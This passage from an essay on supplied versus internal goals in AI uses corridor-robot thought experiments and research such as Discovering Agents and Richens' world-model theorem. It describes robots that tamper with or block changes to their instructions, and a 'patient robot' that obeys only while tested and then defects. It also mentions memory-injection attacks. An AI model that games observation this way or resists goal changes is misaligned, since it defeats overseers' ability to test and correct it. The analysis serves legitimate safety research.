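- The *habit robot* has the card robot's table and nothing else. When it sees L it goes left until it gets to cell 1.
- The *target robot* reads L, adopts the aim of being in cell 1, and works out how to get there. Its aim is that this instruction be fulfilled.
- The *matching robot* aims to be in whichever cell the card names. Its aim is that whatever instruction exists be fulfilled.

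In the corridor as described so far, they make the same moves. To tell them apart, we need an action that affects the card. Suppose every cell has a switch that flips the card between R and L, and that pressing it takes one step, during which the robot stays where it is. A four-step episode starts in cell 2 with the card at R. A robot that heads for cell 5 arrives on its third step and spends two steps there. A robot that presses the switch first and then goes left spends three steps in cell 1 with the card at L.

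The matching robot presses the switch, because doing so gets it three steps of agreement with the card instead of two. The target robot goes right, because it aims to be in cell 5 and changing the card would waste a step. The habit robot also goes right, because its table has no entry for pressing the switch and sends it right from cell 2 when the card shows R.

The matching robot therefore has a general reason to influence its instructions, much as a waiter who wants to fulfill every order has a reason to recommend the soup that is already hot. How it should influence them also depends on what it counts. It should ask for many easy instructions if it wants to fulfill as many as possible, but if it wants to leave as few as possible unfulfilled, it would do best to receive none.

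The target robot has a narrower reason. It doesn't care what anyone asks for later, unless a later instruction would interfere with this one. But suppose it adopts a new target whenever the card changes, and it can foresee that the operator is about to turn R into L. The change would take it away from cell 5, so it has a reason to close the shutter over its card. From cell 2 the matching robot would welcome the same change. (It would resist some others. If it were sitting in cell 1 with the card at L, a change to R would cost it several steps.)

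The habit robot has no reason to do any of this, though training could give it a habit of pressing switches. So the critic's conclusion is alarming mainly if obedience means what it does for the matching robot, and the premises give no reason to think so. Some formal rules for agents whose goals can change aim to remove their incentive to interfere with those changes.

### One rule, many goals

Something in the card robot does stay the same from run to run, which gives the critic's reasoning its appeal, but it doesn't have to be a goal. The philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between the *character* and the *content* of words like "I", "here" and "now" shows why. The character of "I" is a rule that every English speaker knows, roughly that the word refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is what it contributes on a particular occasion, which is Ann when Ann says it and Bob when Bob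 says it. A character is thus a function from contexts to contents, and it stays constant while the contents vary.

The target robot's standing rule works like a character. In a context where the card shows L, it yields the goal of being in cell 1, and in a context where the card shows R, it yields the goal of being in cell 5. The constant rule doesn't imply that the robot has one constant goal, just as the constant meaning of "I" doesn't imply that everyone who uses the word is talking about the same person.

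Kaplan's work also suggests a test for telling the target robot from the matching robot. When Ann is speaking, "I" and "the person speaking" refer to the same woman, but they can refer to different people when we consider what might have happened. "If Bob had been the only one speaking, I would have been silent" is true when Ann says it. If we replace "I" with "the person speaking" and apply that phrase to the imagined situation, the sentence becomes absurd. "I" refers to Ann because she is speaking, but the fact that she is speaking is not part of what she says about herself.

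Once the target robot has read L, its aim is to be in cell 1. Being in cell 5 with the card at R would not count as success by that aim, because the card determined the aim but is not part of it. For a matching robot that has just read L, the same outcome would count as success by its current aim, because the card is part of what that aim is about.

Kaplan's best-known example is "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it in the ordinary way, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Similarly, "My goal is the one on the card" is true of the target robot in every run, but it doesn't follow that the robot would act to keep it true.

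### Stable tastes

Economists have a similar dispute about whether people's tastes change. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes tastes as intractable but necessary to economics, because together with expectations they determine what people choose. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. On their view, one doesn't argue about tastes for the same reason that one doesn't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

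This seems plainly wrong about music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a person hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answered that people don't value hours of music directly. They value music appreciation, M, which they produce from the time t they spend listening and from a stock of skill S that earlier listening has built up:

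M = M(t, S), where S increases with past M.

The utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else, never changes, but the cost of appreciation does. The cost of one more unit today is the value of the listening time it takes, minus the value of the time that today's listening will save later. As skill grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so the cost of appreciation tends to fall and people consume more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect, because euphoria today raises the cost of euphoria tomorrow. A user whose demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to that cost takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria.

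An editor's letter about Stigler and Becker's paper joked that its subtitle was about there being no arguing over differences in household production functions. The joke is fair, because the paper only moves the variation from tastes to the function that turns hours into appreciation. But Stigler and Becker called their thesis "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic", and wanted economists to judge it by how useful its explanations were. It also has testable consequences. If they are right, a tax on an addictive good should reduce addicts' use of it relatively little when the addiction is harmful, and relatively much when it is beneficial.

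The fixed objective matters for obedience because it gives people a reason to manage the thing that varies. In this model, a young listener spends extra time on music partly to enjoy it more later, and someone who foresees what heroin will do to him may never try it. Someone whose tastes simply changed, and who cared only about satisfying his current tastes, would do neither. The listener who invests in skill is like the matching robot, which may spend a step changing its card. So treating a varying factor as part of one fixed aim yields a prediction about behaviour once the agent can affect that factor.

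### Causes and objects of preference

John Broome thought that economists often did this folding by mistake. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, starts with a person who cares about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and whose preferences depend on her age, t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

As she gets older, comfort counts for more. U also rises with t if c is greater than e, but the function contains no information about whether she likes getting older. Dividing it by t/100 gives log c + (100/t − 1) log e, which represents the same preferences at every age but falls as t rises if e is greater than 1. So the semicolon separates the objects of preference, meaning the things she ranks, from age, which is a cause of her ranking. Broome adds that one thing can be both, as when comfort is addictive, but that its two roles remain distinct.

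His addiction example shows what goes wrong when someone replaces the semicolon with a comma. Suppose the weight a person puts on comfort is the amount of comfort she actually has, divided by 100. When she has 60 units of comfort, she prefers a life with 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, and when she has 40 units, she prefers the second life. Treating the comfort she has and the comfort she considers as the same variable doesn't show which life is better overall. Doing this to the first form of the function makes the two lives exactly equal, while doing it to the second form puts the life with 40 of comfort well ahead. Both forms represented her original preferences equally well, so those preferences don't determine an overall ranking.

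The same thing happens in the corridor. The redescription in the previous section rewarded the robot equally for obeying either card, but its behaviour didn't require equal rewards. As long as the robot couldn't change the card, the engineer could give it 10 points per step for cell 5 with card R and keep the reward for L at 1 without changing the best policy. The engineer could then bring back the switch and start the robot in cell 2.

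| Card at the start | What the robot does | Score with equal pay | Score with tenfold pay for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Obeys | 4 | 4 |
| L | Presses the switch, then obeys | 1 | 10 |
| R | Obeys | 2 | 20 |
| R | Presses the switch, then obeys | 3 | 3 |

If obeying either instruction earns the same reward, the robot should press the switch when the card shows R and leave it alone when the card shows L. If obeying one earns ten times as much as obeying the other, it should do the opposite. Both objectives fit the card robot's original table equally well. Obedience as an overall aim therefore requires specifying how much obeying each instruction counts relative to the others, which cannot be inferred from a record of perfect obedience.

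Broome's main target was an argument about comparing different people's wellbeing. John Harsanyi and others had proposed that a single function gives everyone's preferences from the causes of those preferences, and that this universal function expresses preferences we all share. Broome accepted that there is such a function but denied that it expresses shared preferences. He preferred being an academic to being a financial adviser, even though he knew he would think otherwise if he had a financial adviser's values. The universal function contains a separate ranking for each set of causes, not a single ranking that covers them all. The obedience objection rests on the same mistake, inferring that there is one goal for all cards because there is one rule for all cards. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, later found preferences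 that cover all sets of causes easier to make sense of than critics had supposed, but still didn't think they were a promising basis for comparing wellbeing.

### Consequentializing

Consequentialism is the view that one should always bring about the best available outcome. Many moral rules seem to conflict with it, such as a rule against killing one person even to prevent two other killings. To *consequentialize* such a rule is to rank outcomes so that following the rule always produces the best one, usually by counting who did what to whom as part of the outcome. If every moral theory could be consequentialized, consequentialism would not exclude any of them.

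The philosopher Campbell Brown argued that not every theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism, if consequentialism means maximising one and the same good. He identified three conditions that a theory has to meet. It must give the same verdict to everyone who faces the same possible outcomes, it must always leave at least one permissible option, and its verdicts in different choices must fit together into a single ranking.

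A rule that requires each person to avoid killing with their own hands fails the requirement that everyone get the same verdict. If Ann kills a stranger in one outcome and Bob does in the other, the rule requires Ann to choose the outcome in which Bob kills, and Bob to choose the one in which Ann does. Describing the outcomes in more detail won't help, since both of them face the same two fully described outcomes. Some consequentialists make the construction work by giving each person their own ranking of outcomes, but then "do what is best" no longer names an aim that Ann and Bob share.

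The target robot is in the same position as Ann and Bob. Suppose we offer it a fixed choice between two complete futures, one ending in cell 1 under card L and the other ending in cell 5 under card R. It chooses the first if it has just read L and the second if it has just read R, so no single ranking of the two futures explains both choices. We can still give it a separate ranking for each card, but that amounts to restoring Broome's semicolon. The matching robot makes the same choice whichever card it has just read, or is indifferent both times. We can therefore find out whether a system has one fixed aim of obedience by offering it choices between futures that contain different instructions.

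Brown's result is consistent with the proof that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because the proof allows the ranking to change with the chooser's situation, while Brown keeps it fixed.

### Whether capable systems need a fixed outermost goal

Some people also treat the idea that reliable pursuit requires a standing aim as a prediction about what training will produce. Much of the writing on advanced AI assumes that a very capable system will have one final goal that directs all its other thinking and never changes in response to it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called this a wrapper structure and asked why anyone should expect it.

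Human beings are the obvious counterexample. People became far more capable than other apes, yet their goals change over a lifetime, often with their approval. A child who loves spaceships may grow up to love astronautical engineering and later the theory of spin glasses, and the adult would not want to be stuck with the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. Nostalgebraist suggested that our abilities are general tools that we can apply to many ends without a fixed goal directing them. He accepted that a system with a fixed final goal would try to keep it, but that doesn't explain how the system would come to have one. He thought the answer mattered a great deal, because a system without such a goal might be open to persuasion and unsure of its own values, as people are, while one with such a goal would be in conflict with everyone who did not share it exactly.

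One reply was that shifting goals are unstable. If Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon, human Alice has good reason to chain up the werewolf, or the two might agree to merge into a single creature whose aims are a compromise between theirs. This argument assumes that each Alice cares about what happens while the other is in charge. A target robot whose goal covers only the current episode doesn't care what the next card will make it do.

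Thane Ruthenis defended the fixed goal with an argument about training, which repeatedly adjusts a system so that it scores better on some measure. In a narrow range of situations, habits and rules of thumb are enough, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without having goals. But in a sufficiently varied set of situations, every rule of thumb and every approximate goal will fail somewhere, and training will correct it. Ruthenis concluded that a system can score well everywhere only if it represents the thing being measured and pursues it directly, and that training would remove any other goal because it would at some point be a distraction. He expected real training to be messier than this and possibly to stop halfway, as he thought it had with people.

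His main critic replied that a high score doesn't show which goal produced it, since a clever system with a different goal could score just as well by acting as if it had the predicted one. A system can also avoid the situations in which training would correct it. The critic also suspected that the argument was circular, because if the system turned out not to have the predicted goal, one could always say that its training had not been varied enough.

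They then discussed a system that has trained on thousands of games and wins at one it has never seen. Ruthenis thought it must contain a general notion of winning from which it works out what to do in each new game. The critic thought it might just recognise cues. For example, if everybody has a gun and is either red or blue, it tries shooting at the other team. "Winning" would then be our name for what the system's goals have in common, not one of its goals. Ruthenis asked what practical difference this would make, and another of the critic's examples gives an answer. Animals pursue food, safety and mates, all of which tend to spread their genes. An animal whose goal was to spread its genes would be very interested to learn that it could clone itself, while one that wanted food, safety and mates would carry on as before.

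"Obey" could relate to a language model's many tasks as "win" relates to the games. If Ruthenis is right, training on a huge variety of instructions will tend to produce a matching robot, a system that represents fulfilling the instruction, whatever it is, as its aim. But if no training episode includes a switch, the habit robot, the target robot and the matching robot all score the same, so which one training produces would depend on something other than the score, such as which is easiest for the network to learn. A habit may not extend to new instructions, but the target robot's standing rule can extend to a card the robot has never seen without becoming an aim.

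It isn't always clear what would count as a wrapper, either. One reader of nostalgebraist imagined an AI that maximises paperclips but has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It might learn that paperclips are for holding paper together, and so make sure that people and paper continue to exist. It would also be easy to fool, since people could redirect it by using the word for something else. Its formula never changes, but what it makes depends on what people say. If its goal is to have as many as possible of whatever people call paperclips, it is a matching robot, and it has a reason to get people to use the word for something easy to make.

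A system that represents obedience as an aim can also reconsider it. In a discussion of whether language models might revise their goals, one participant compared following instructions to thirst. People can ask whether they want to be thirsty, but they can't decide to stop, and developers have used enormous amounts of computation to make models follow instructions. The other pointed to hunger strikers, who adopted a goal that overrode the drives that had kept them alive, sometimes until they died. He expected that a model might conclude that it had misunderstood its main goal and act on the new interpretation. Both could be right about different systems. A habit of obedience may be as hard to reason away as thirst, but if obedience is an aim, the system can reinterpret what it requires or weigh it against something else it wants.

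## What changes when the goal input changes

Unlike the fixed robot, the habit robot, the target robot and the matching robot all turn round when the card changes, though for different reasons. This dependence on the goal input is the first of three candidates for a real difference between supplied and internal goals, and the easiest to test.

### Swapping the card

Pick a state s and a goal g, and note what the system does. Then set the goal input to another value g′, keep everything else as it was, and compare. The system depends on its goal input in state s if

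π(a | s, g) ≠ π(a | s, g′) for some action a.

The card robot depends on the card in all five cells, and the fixed robot in none.

"Everything else" includes the system's memory. If a robot reads the card once and stores the letter, swapping the card halfway through the episode will have no effect, so the tester should swap it before the robot reads it.

The tester also has to set the card, because only watching the robot can mislead her. Suppose a robot ignores the card and always goes to the nearer end of the corridor. Its operator likes quick results, so she shows L when it starts in cell 2 and R when it starts in cell 4. In her records, the robot has gone to the end shown on the card every time. But if she shows R when it starts in cell 2, it will still go left.

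Redescribing the system doesn't change the outcome. If the card counts as part of the state, swapping it means starting the robot in (3, R) instead of (3, L). The card robot still turns round, and the robot with the painted lens still doesn't. People who agree on the system boundary and on which inputs to cover must also agree on the test result, whether they call the machine a service or an agent. So the difference between supplied and internal goals is not purely verbal.

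### Measuring the dependence

Dependence comes in degrees, and mutual information is one way to measure it. The mutual information between the card G and the robot's first move A is

I(G; A) = H(A) − H(A | G),

where H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about the move before seeing the card, and H(A | G) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

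Suppose the tester chooses the card by tossing a fair coin and the robot starts in cell 3. If the robot always obeys, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about its direction before seeing the card and none afterwards, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the robot ignores the card and always goes left, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the mutual information is 0. If the robot obeys 90% of the time, it is still equally likely to go either way before the observer sees the card. Seeing the card reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits, little more than half that of the robot that always obeys.

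The perverse robot, which goes right for L and left for R, also scores 1 bit, so the measure detects dependence on the card whether or not the robot obeys it. The score also varies with how often the tester uses each card. If L comes up nine times in ten, even a perfectly obedient robot scores only 0.47 bits, since the observer could usually have guessed the move without seeing the card. Measuring only the first move can also miss dependence that appears later. A robot that always steps left before reading the card scores 0 on its first move and 1 bit on its second.

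### Crossing the wires

The habit robot scores a full bit without steering towards anything, since it only looks up moves in a table. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) separates such cases by defining an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

In the paper's running example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. By contrast,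 a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't grow if someone widens the pipe.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish a rule change that lasts for many episodes, to which the mouse can adapt, from a change in a single episode after the mouse's habits have settled.

In the corridor, suppose an engineer crosses the wires so that the command "left" moves each robot right and "right" moves it left. If each robot then gets whatever news or practice it can use, the rewiring affects their commands as follows.

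| Robot | If someone swaps the card | If someone crosses the wires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot with a table of moves | Same commands | Same commands |
| Fixed robot that stores "cell 1" and plans | Same commands | New commands |
| Habit robot | New commands | Same commands |
| Target robot | New commands | New commands |

With crossed wires and card L, the habit robot keeps commanding "left" and ends up against the right-hand wall. Kenton's definition thus adds a test of whether the system picks its moves for their effects, but not of where its goal came from. The fixed robot that plans is an agent under this definition, although nobody can give it a new destination by changing the card.

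The two kinds of sensitivity can also belong to different parts of one machine. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a component called the critic rates each available action, and another called the actor takes the action with the highest rating. Kenton and colleagues treat both as agents. If actions start to have different effects but the ratings stay the same, the actor carries on as before, while the critic has a reason to change. The actor alone looks like a system that follows a supplied goal, but the pair together steers the world towards reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that a diagram with only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

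Kenton and colleagues' definition has some surprising consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Similarly, the training of a reinforcement learner counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not, because it no longer changes. Excluding the finished policy seems right for the habit robot. It is less clearly right for a finished network that can read a notice about the wires and act on it, because people also adapt when told about a change, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents for that reason.

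They also object to an earlier proposal, close to Fernandez's test, that an agent is a system whose behaviour can be compressed by describing it in terms of an objective. If the system makes only one choice between two options, there is nothing to compress. A definition based on what a system actually does could also count the rock as an agent.

### What competence at many goals implies

Two cards are enough to show that a robot responds to its goal input. With a large enough variety of goals, its responses also show what it has learned about its surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at enough different goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also show that an outsider can extract this model by looking only at how the agent's choices vary with its goals.

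The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities stay constant. The agent always sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually, and goals can be joined by "or". The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

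Suppose the floor between cells 3 and 4 is slippery. A move to the right from cell 3 succeeds with probability P, and otherwise leaves the robot in cell 3. An outsider who wants to know P can proceed like this:

1. Start the robot in cell 2 with an either-or goal. Either it begins by moving right, then tries the slippery crossing N times and succeeds at most k times, or it begins by moving left, then tries N times and succeeds more than k times.
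2. Watch the first move, which commits the robot to one half of the goal. Let X be the number of successes in N tries. Moving right reveals that Pr(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − δ) Pr(X > k). Moving left reveals that Pr(X > k) is at least (1 − δ) Pr(X ≤ k).
3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to N. When k is small, "more than k" is the better bet, and when k is large, "at most k" is. The value of k at which the robot switches, divided by N, is an estimate of P.

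With P = 0.5 and N = 25, the chance of at most 11 successes is about 0.35, at most 12 is exactly 0.5, and at most 13 is about 0.65. A perfect robot therefore switches at 12 or 13, and the outsider's estimate is 0.48 or 0.52. The outsider recovers the whole transition rule by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

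√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each try adds two sub-goals (get to cell 3 and move right, then land in the required place) and the opening move adds one, so N tries give a depth of 2N + 1. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 at n = 51, which is 25 tries, and √(0.5/200) = 0.05 at n = 201, which is 100 tries. Halving the error thus takes about four times the depth. Competence can be traded for depth, too. An agent that has only a quarter of the best possible chance of success at depth 201 gets the same bound, 0.10, as a perfect agent at depth 51. (When δ is small and n is large the error falls faster, which is why the perfect robot did so much better than 0.10.)

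An experiment tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The estimates had a mean error of 0.157 at depth 50 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience, and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not strictly apply, but the method still worked. These agents planned with an explicit model of the world, so the experiment is good evidence that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model must acquire one. That claim rests on the proof.

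The proof shows that the policy contains the information in the agent's model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues explicitly say that the proof supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues isn't trivial in the way many results of this kind are, because it applies only to policies that succeed in the actual environment, and most don't. One can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random, for the same reason that Shah's twitching creature maximises something. Richens and colleagues also note that the "model" in the good regulator theorem of 1970 could be a policy that takes the same action in every state, although that theorem is often said to prove that anything that controls a system must be a model of it.

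### Short goals and single goals

The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider *myopic* goals, which the agent must achieve immediately after its first action, and prove that even a perfect policy for all such goals puts no limit on the transition probabilities. In the corridor, for example, a robot in cell 3 that has to be in cell 4 after one move should go right whether P is 1% or 99%, since no other move could get it there. Likewise, the original card robot's first move carries a full bit of information about the card but none about P, because with card R the robot goes right however slippery the floor is.

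*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two halves of an either-or goal always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also simplified the goals. Written out in full, "at most 12 successes in 25 tries" is a list of 16,777,216 alternative sequences. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives at a time, such as "one success in one try, or two failures in two tries". If a perfect agent goes for the single success, P must be at least (1 − P)², which means P is at least 0.38. With enough questions like this, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

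The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully see its surroundings, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive, and even when every state looks the same to the agent. His explanation is that the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it has made enough tries, and it only has to get the opening bet right. He suspects that a penalty for taking too long could make the result false.

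Redescribing a fixed-objective agent as goal-conditioned does not make any of this apply to it. If its set of goals has one member, g₀, its policy supplies at most one inequality about P. Richens and colleagues say that fully determining the environment requires knowing the policy for multiple goals. Letting the agent accept every goal and ignore them all doesn't help either. The fixed robot moves left from cell 2 whatever the instruction, which commits it to "more than k" successes even when k equals N, where that is impossible. Its failure rate is then 1, which makes the bound's denominator zero. The theorem gives no reason to think the fixed robot contains an excellent map of the corridor, though it might, just as a chess program contains a lot of information about chess.

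The opposite redescription is harmless. If we count the goal as part of the state and say that the agent maximises the single objective R\*, the outsider can still ask all the same questions by changing that part of the state. Under either description, the theorem depends on how the agent's choices vary with the goal and on how successful those choices are.

The theorem assumes competence at a wide range of goals, which real systems may not have. *AnyGoal* (2026) introduces a benchmark for *world models*, systems that predict what will happen next, and tests them on behaviour aimed at goals that were not in their training data. The new goals combine familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways, and the models still have difficulty. The benchmark tests predictors, not agents, so the results don't contradict the theorem. But they suggest that what a system learns while pursuing some goals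 may not transfer to others. If so, the theorem's premise is hard to satisfy.

### Building the separation in

An agent that meets the premise needs knowledge that is useful for many goals and a mechanism that applies it to the current one. Engineers can build these as separate parts. An older example is the agent described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which DeepMind trained on hundreds of thousands of games in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured objects, ramps and other players. Each player receives a goal as a logical formula with one or more options. For example, a player might be able to meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one or by being near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it.

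At each moment, one part of the agent's neural network summarises everything the agent has seen so far, without receiving the goal. The goal then enters through what Stooke and colleagues call a goal-attention module, which encodes the goal as a query and uses it to pick out the relevant parts of the summary. The module does the same for each option in the goal and estimates how much reward the agent would get by pursuing only that option until the episode ends. If the estimate for one option is higher than the current estimate for the whole goal, the agent switches to that option.

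If a tester changed the goal and kept the agent's observations the same, the summary would be identical and only the later computation could change. Over a whole game, however, the goal also affects what the agent observes. An agent whose goal is the purple sphere looks for purple things, so after a minute its summary contains clues to its goal. Training also shaped the summary by rewarding success at many goals, so the summary may leave out information that none of them required. A language model usually receives its instructions and everything else as one stream of text, so it has no built-in separation between the goal and the summary, and researchers who want to find the goal have to look for it in the network's internal activity.

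Neither the theorem nor the XLand design rules out an internal goal. Knowledge that is useful for any goal a user might supply would also be useful for an internal one.

### Obeying for another reason

Suppose a patient robot's only aim is to spend as many steps as possible in cell 1 over 110 episodes. It always starts in cell 3, so it can spend at most three steps per episode in cell 1. The operator watches only the first ten episodes, in which she chooses the card by coin toss and scraps any robot that disobeys.

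If the patient robot ignores an R during the tests, it gains three steps in cell 1 but loses the 300 it could have had later. So it obeys every card in the tests, much as an employee on probation who dislikes the job but wants to keep it would follow instructions. From the eleventh episode on, it goes left every time. The mutual information between card and first move is 1 bit while the operator is looking and 0 afterwards.

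A robot that always goes left would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten tests, so a pass is strong evidence against a painted lens. But the card robot and the patient robot are both certain to pass, so the tests can't distinguish between them. Dependence on the goal input is good evidence that a system takes supplied goals. It doesn't rule out an internal goal that the system pursues by taking them.

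The two robots have different policies once the state includes whether anyone is watching. A tester could see the difference by swapping the card while keeping "nobody is watching" fixed, but she would have to watch the robots, which changes the state. A hidden camera would solve this problem in the corridor, but a more capable system might notice the camera or guess that there is one.

She could also vary the reasons for obeying, as studies of human compliance do. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets out several theories from law, economics and psychology and uses them to design experiments on AI systems. If people obey to avoid penalties, compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty, and the wording of the rule shouldn't matter. If they obey because they consider an authority legitimate, it should matter who issued the rule. A theory's wrong predictions can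 be informative too. When some daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they took the fine as the price of permission.

Kenton and colleagues offer a formal test of this kind for whether an agent values something in itself or only for what it leads to. The tester cuts the link between the thing and its consequences, makes sure the agent knows this, and then checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how to bring the thing about. The mouse cares which square it lands on only because of the cheese. If it knew that its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice.

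To test the patient robot's obedience, the operator promises to keep it running whatever it does and announces that L now means cell 2. A robot that aims at obedience for its own sake will go to cell 2 when it sees an L, but the patient robot will go to cell 1 whichever card it sees. Changing the meaning of L without the promise would not have distinguished the two robots, because the patient robot would also have had good reason to learn the new rule.

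The difficulty is making sure the agent knows. If the patient robot doubts the promise, it will treat the announcement as an eleventh test and go to cell 2. So disobedience after the announcement shows that a robot had been obeying for some further reason, but continued obedience is inconclusive because the robot may not have believed the operator.

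## What carries over from one task to the next

The patient robot obeyed ten cards in a row because of an aim that outlasted all of them. This suggests a second way supplied and internal goals may really differ, which is that only internal goals persist after the task ends. In the corridor, it is easy to see what persists because the card changes between episodes and the wiring doesn't. A language model has more than these two layers, some of which change every minute and others a few times a year.

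### Four layers of a language model

Suppose an airline builds a travel assistant on a language model rented from a developer. Four things determine what the assistant does when a traveller asks for help. The *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusted. The *system prompt* is text that the airline puts at the start of every conversation, including the line "recommend our partner hotels". The *stored memory* is a file of notes from earlier conversations with this traveller. The *task prompt* is what she types today, such as "find me a cheap room in Lisbon".

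The airline and the traveller disagree only about where the system ends and its input begins. Recommending partner hotels is a supplied goal for the airline, since an employee can delete the instruction, but an internal goal for the traveller, because the assistant pursues it whatever she types.

| Layer | Boundary around the computer | Around the weights | Around the airline's product | Around this traveller's assistant |
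|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Stored memory | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Part of the system |
| System prompt | Supplied | Supplied | Part of the system | Part of the system |
| Weights | Supplied | Part of the system | Part of the system | Part of the system |

In the first column even the weights are an input, like the chess program on its laptop.

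Whether a goal seems internal also depends on the timescale. During one conversation the system prompt never changes, and the traveller can vary only what she types. She can discover that the assistant favours certain hotels, but she can't easily tell whether the preference comes from the prompt or the weights. Over a year the airline might use ten system prompts and two sets of weights, and someone with a record of the whole year would see both as things that people supply and replace. So a claim that a goal is internal has to specify a boundary and a period.

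Memory is hard to classify as supplied or internal, because the assistant writes much of it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that long-term memory changes how long a prompt's contents last, so summarising a conversation becomes a way of writing the system's state. The notes are an input within one session, like the card on the wall, but across sessions they are partly the assistant's own output. The survey also describes attacks in which outsiders get text from an email into an agent's memory. A note reading "prefers the Hotel Tejo" might record what the traveller said, what the assistant guessed or what the hotel sent, and the note may not show which.

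Much of what carries over is not a goal. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) mentions Voyager, an agent that stores skills and retrieves them for new tasks. A stored skill can help with whatever goal comes next, just as a map of the corridor would help with either card.

### A goal that turns into a constant

*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) describes a system in which the goal starts as an input and ends up inside the program. Craftax is a survival game with nine floors, numbered 0 to 8. A player has 100,000 actions to gather materials, fight monsters and descend to a final boss. AI coding agents first wrote a program with one objective, reaching floor 8, and refined it until it succeeded in about half its games. They then divided a later version into a machine, which holds the maps, predictions and skills, and a rule program,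 which holds the strategy.

Next, coding agents wrote a *goal compiler*, a program that takes a task as input and produces a new rule program for the same machine. One task was to reach floor 1, return to floor 0, collect six coal while keeping at least two, and then reach floor 2. The compiler stores the destinations as the constants [1, 0, −1, 2], where −1 marks the stage for collecting coal, the amount to collect as [0, 0, 6, 0], and the reserve to keep as [0, 0, 2, 0]. It also writes a rule for carrying out the stages. The resulting program has no goal input and attempts this task in every game it plays.

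Before compilation the goal is supplied. If the boundary includes only the finished program, the goal is internal and stays the same every time the program runs. This is partial application in working software. Gallego also compared two ways of running the original rule program: through an interpreter, which reads the rules as input, and as a single program with the rules built in. Both chose the same action at each of about 15.6 million decisions, but the built-in version took half the time per decision. The owner of the compiler can compile a program for a new task without further training, while someone who has only the finished program would have to edit it.

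Gallego tested five compilers on 48 tasks they had not encountered during development. Their programs succeeded in 71% of trials. The original program, which ignored the tasks, still succeeded in 32%, presumably because a program heading for floor 8 passes through many of the places named in the tasks. A program pursuing an internal goal can therefore appear to follow an instruction if the place named in the instruction happens to be on its route.

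The compiler removes the original objective, the rule for descending to floor 8, but every compiled program keeps the original's rules for survival and safety. These rules take priority over the rule for the task, and staying alive helps with almost any task in the game.

Gallego uses "internal goal" in a different sense, to mean a subroutine that the program starts, suspends and finishes while it plays. His external goals are the supplied tasks. For instance, the goal of exploring floor 7 can stay active in the background while the program goes back to floor 6 for food. Internal goals persist from one action to the next but end no later than the game does, and a program can have many of them while working on a supplied task.

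### How long a goal lasts and how far it reaches

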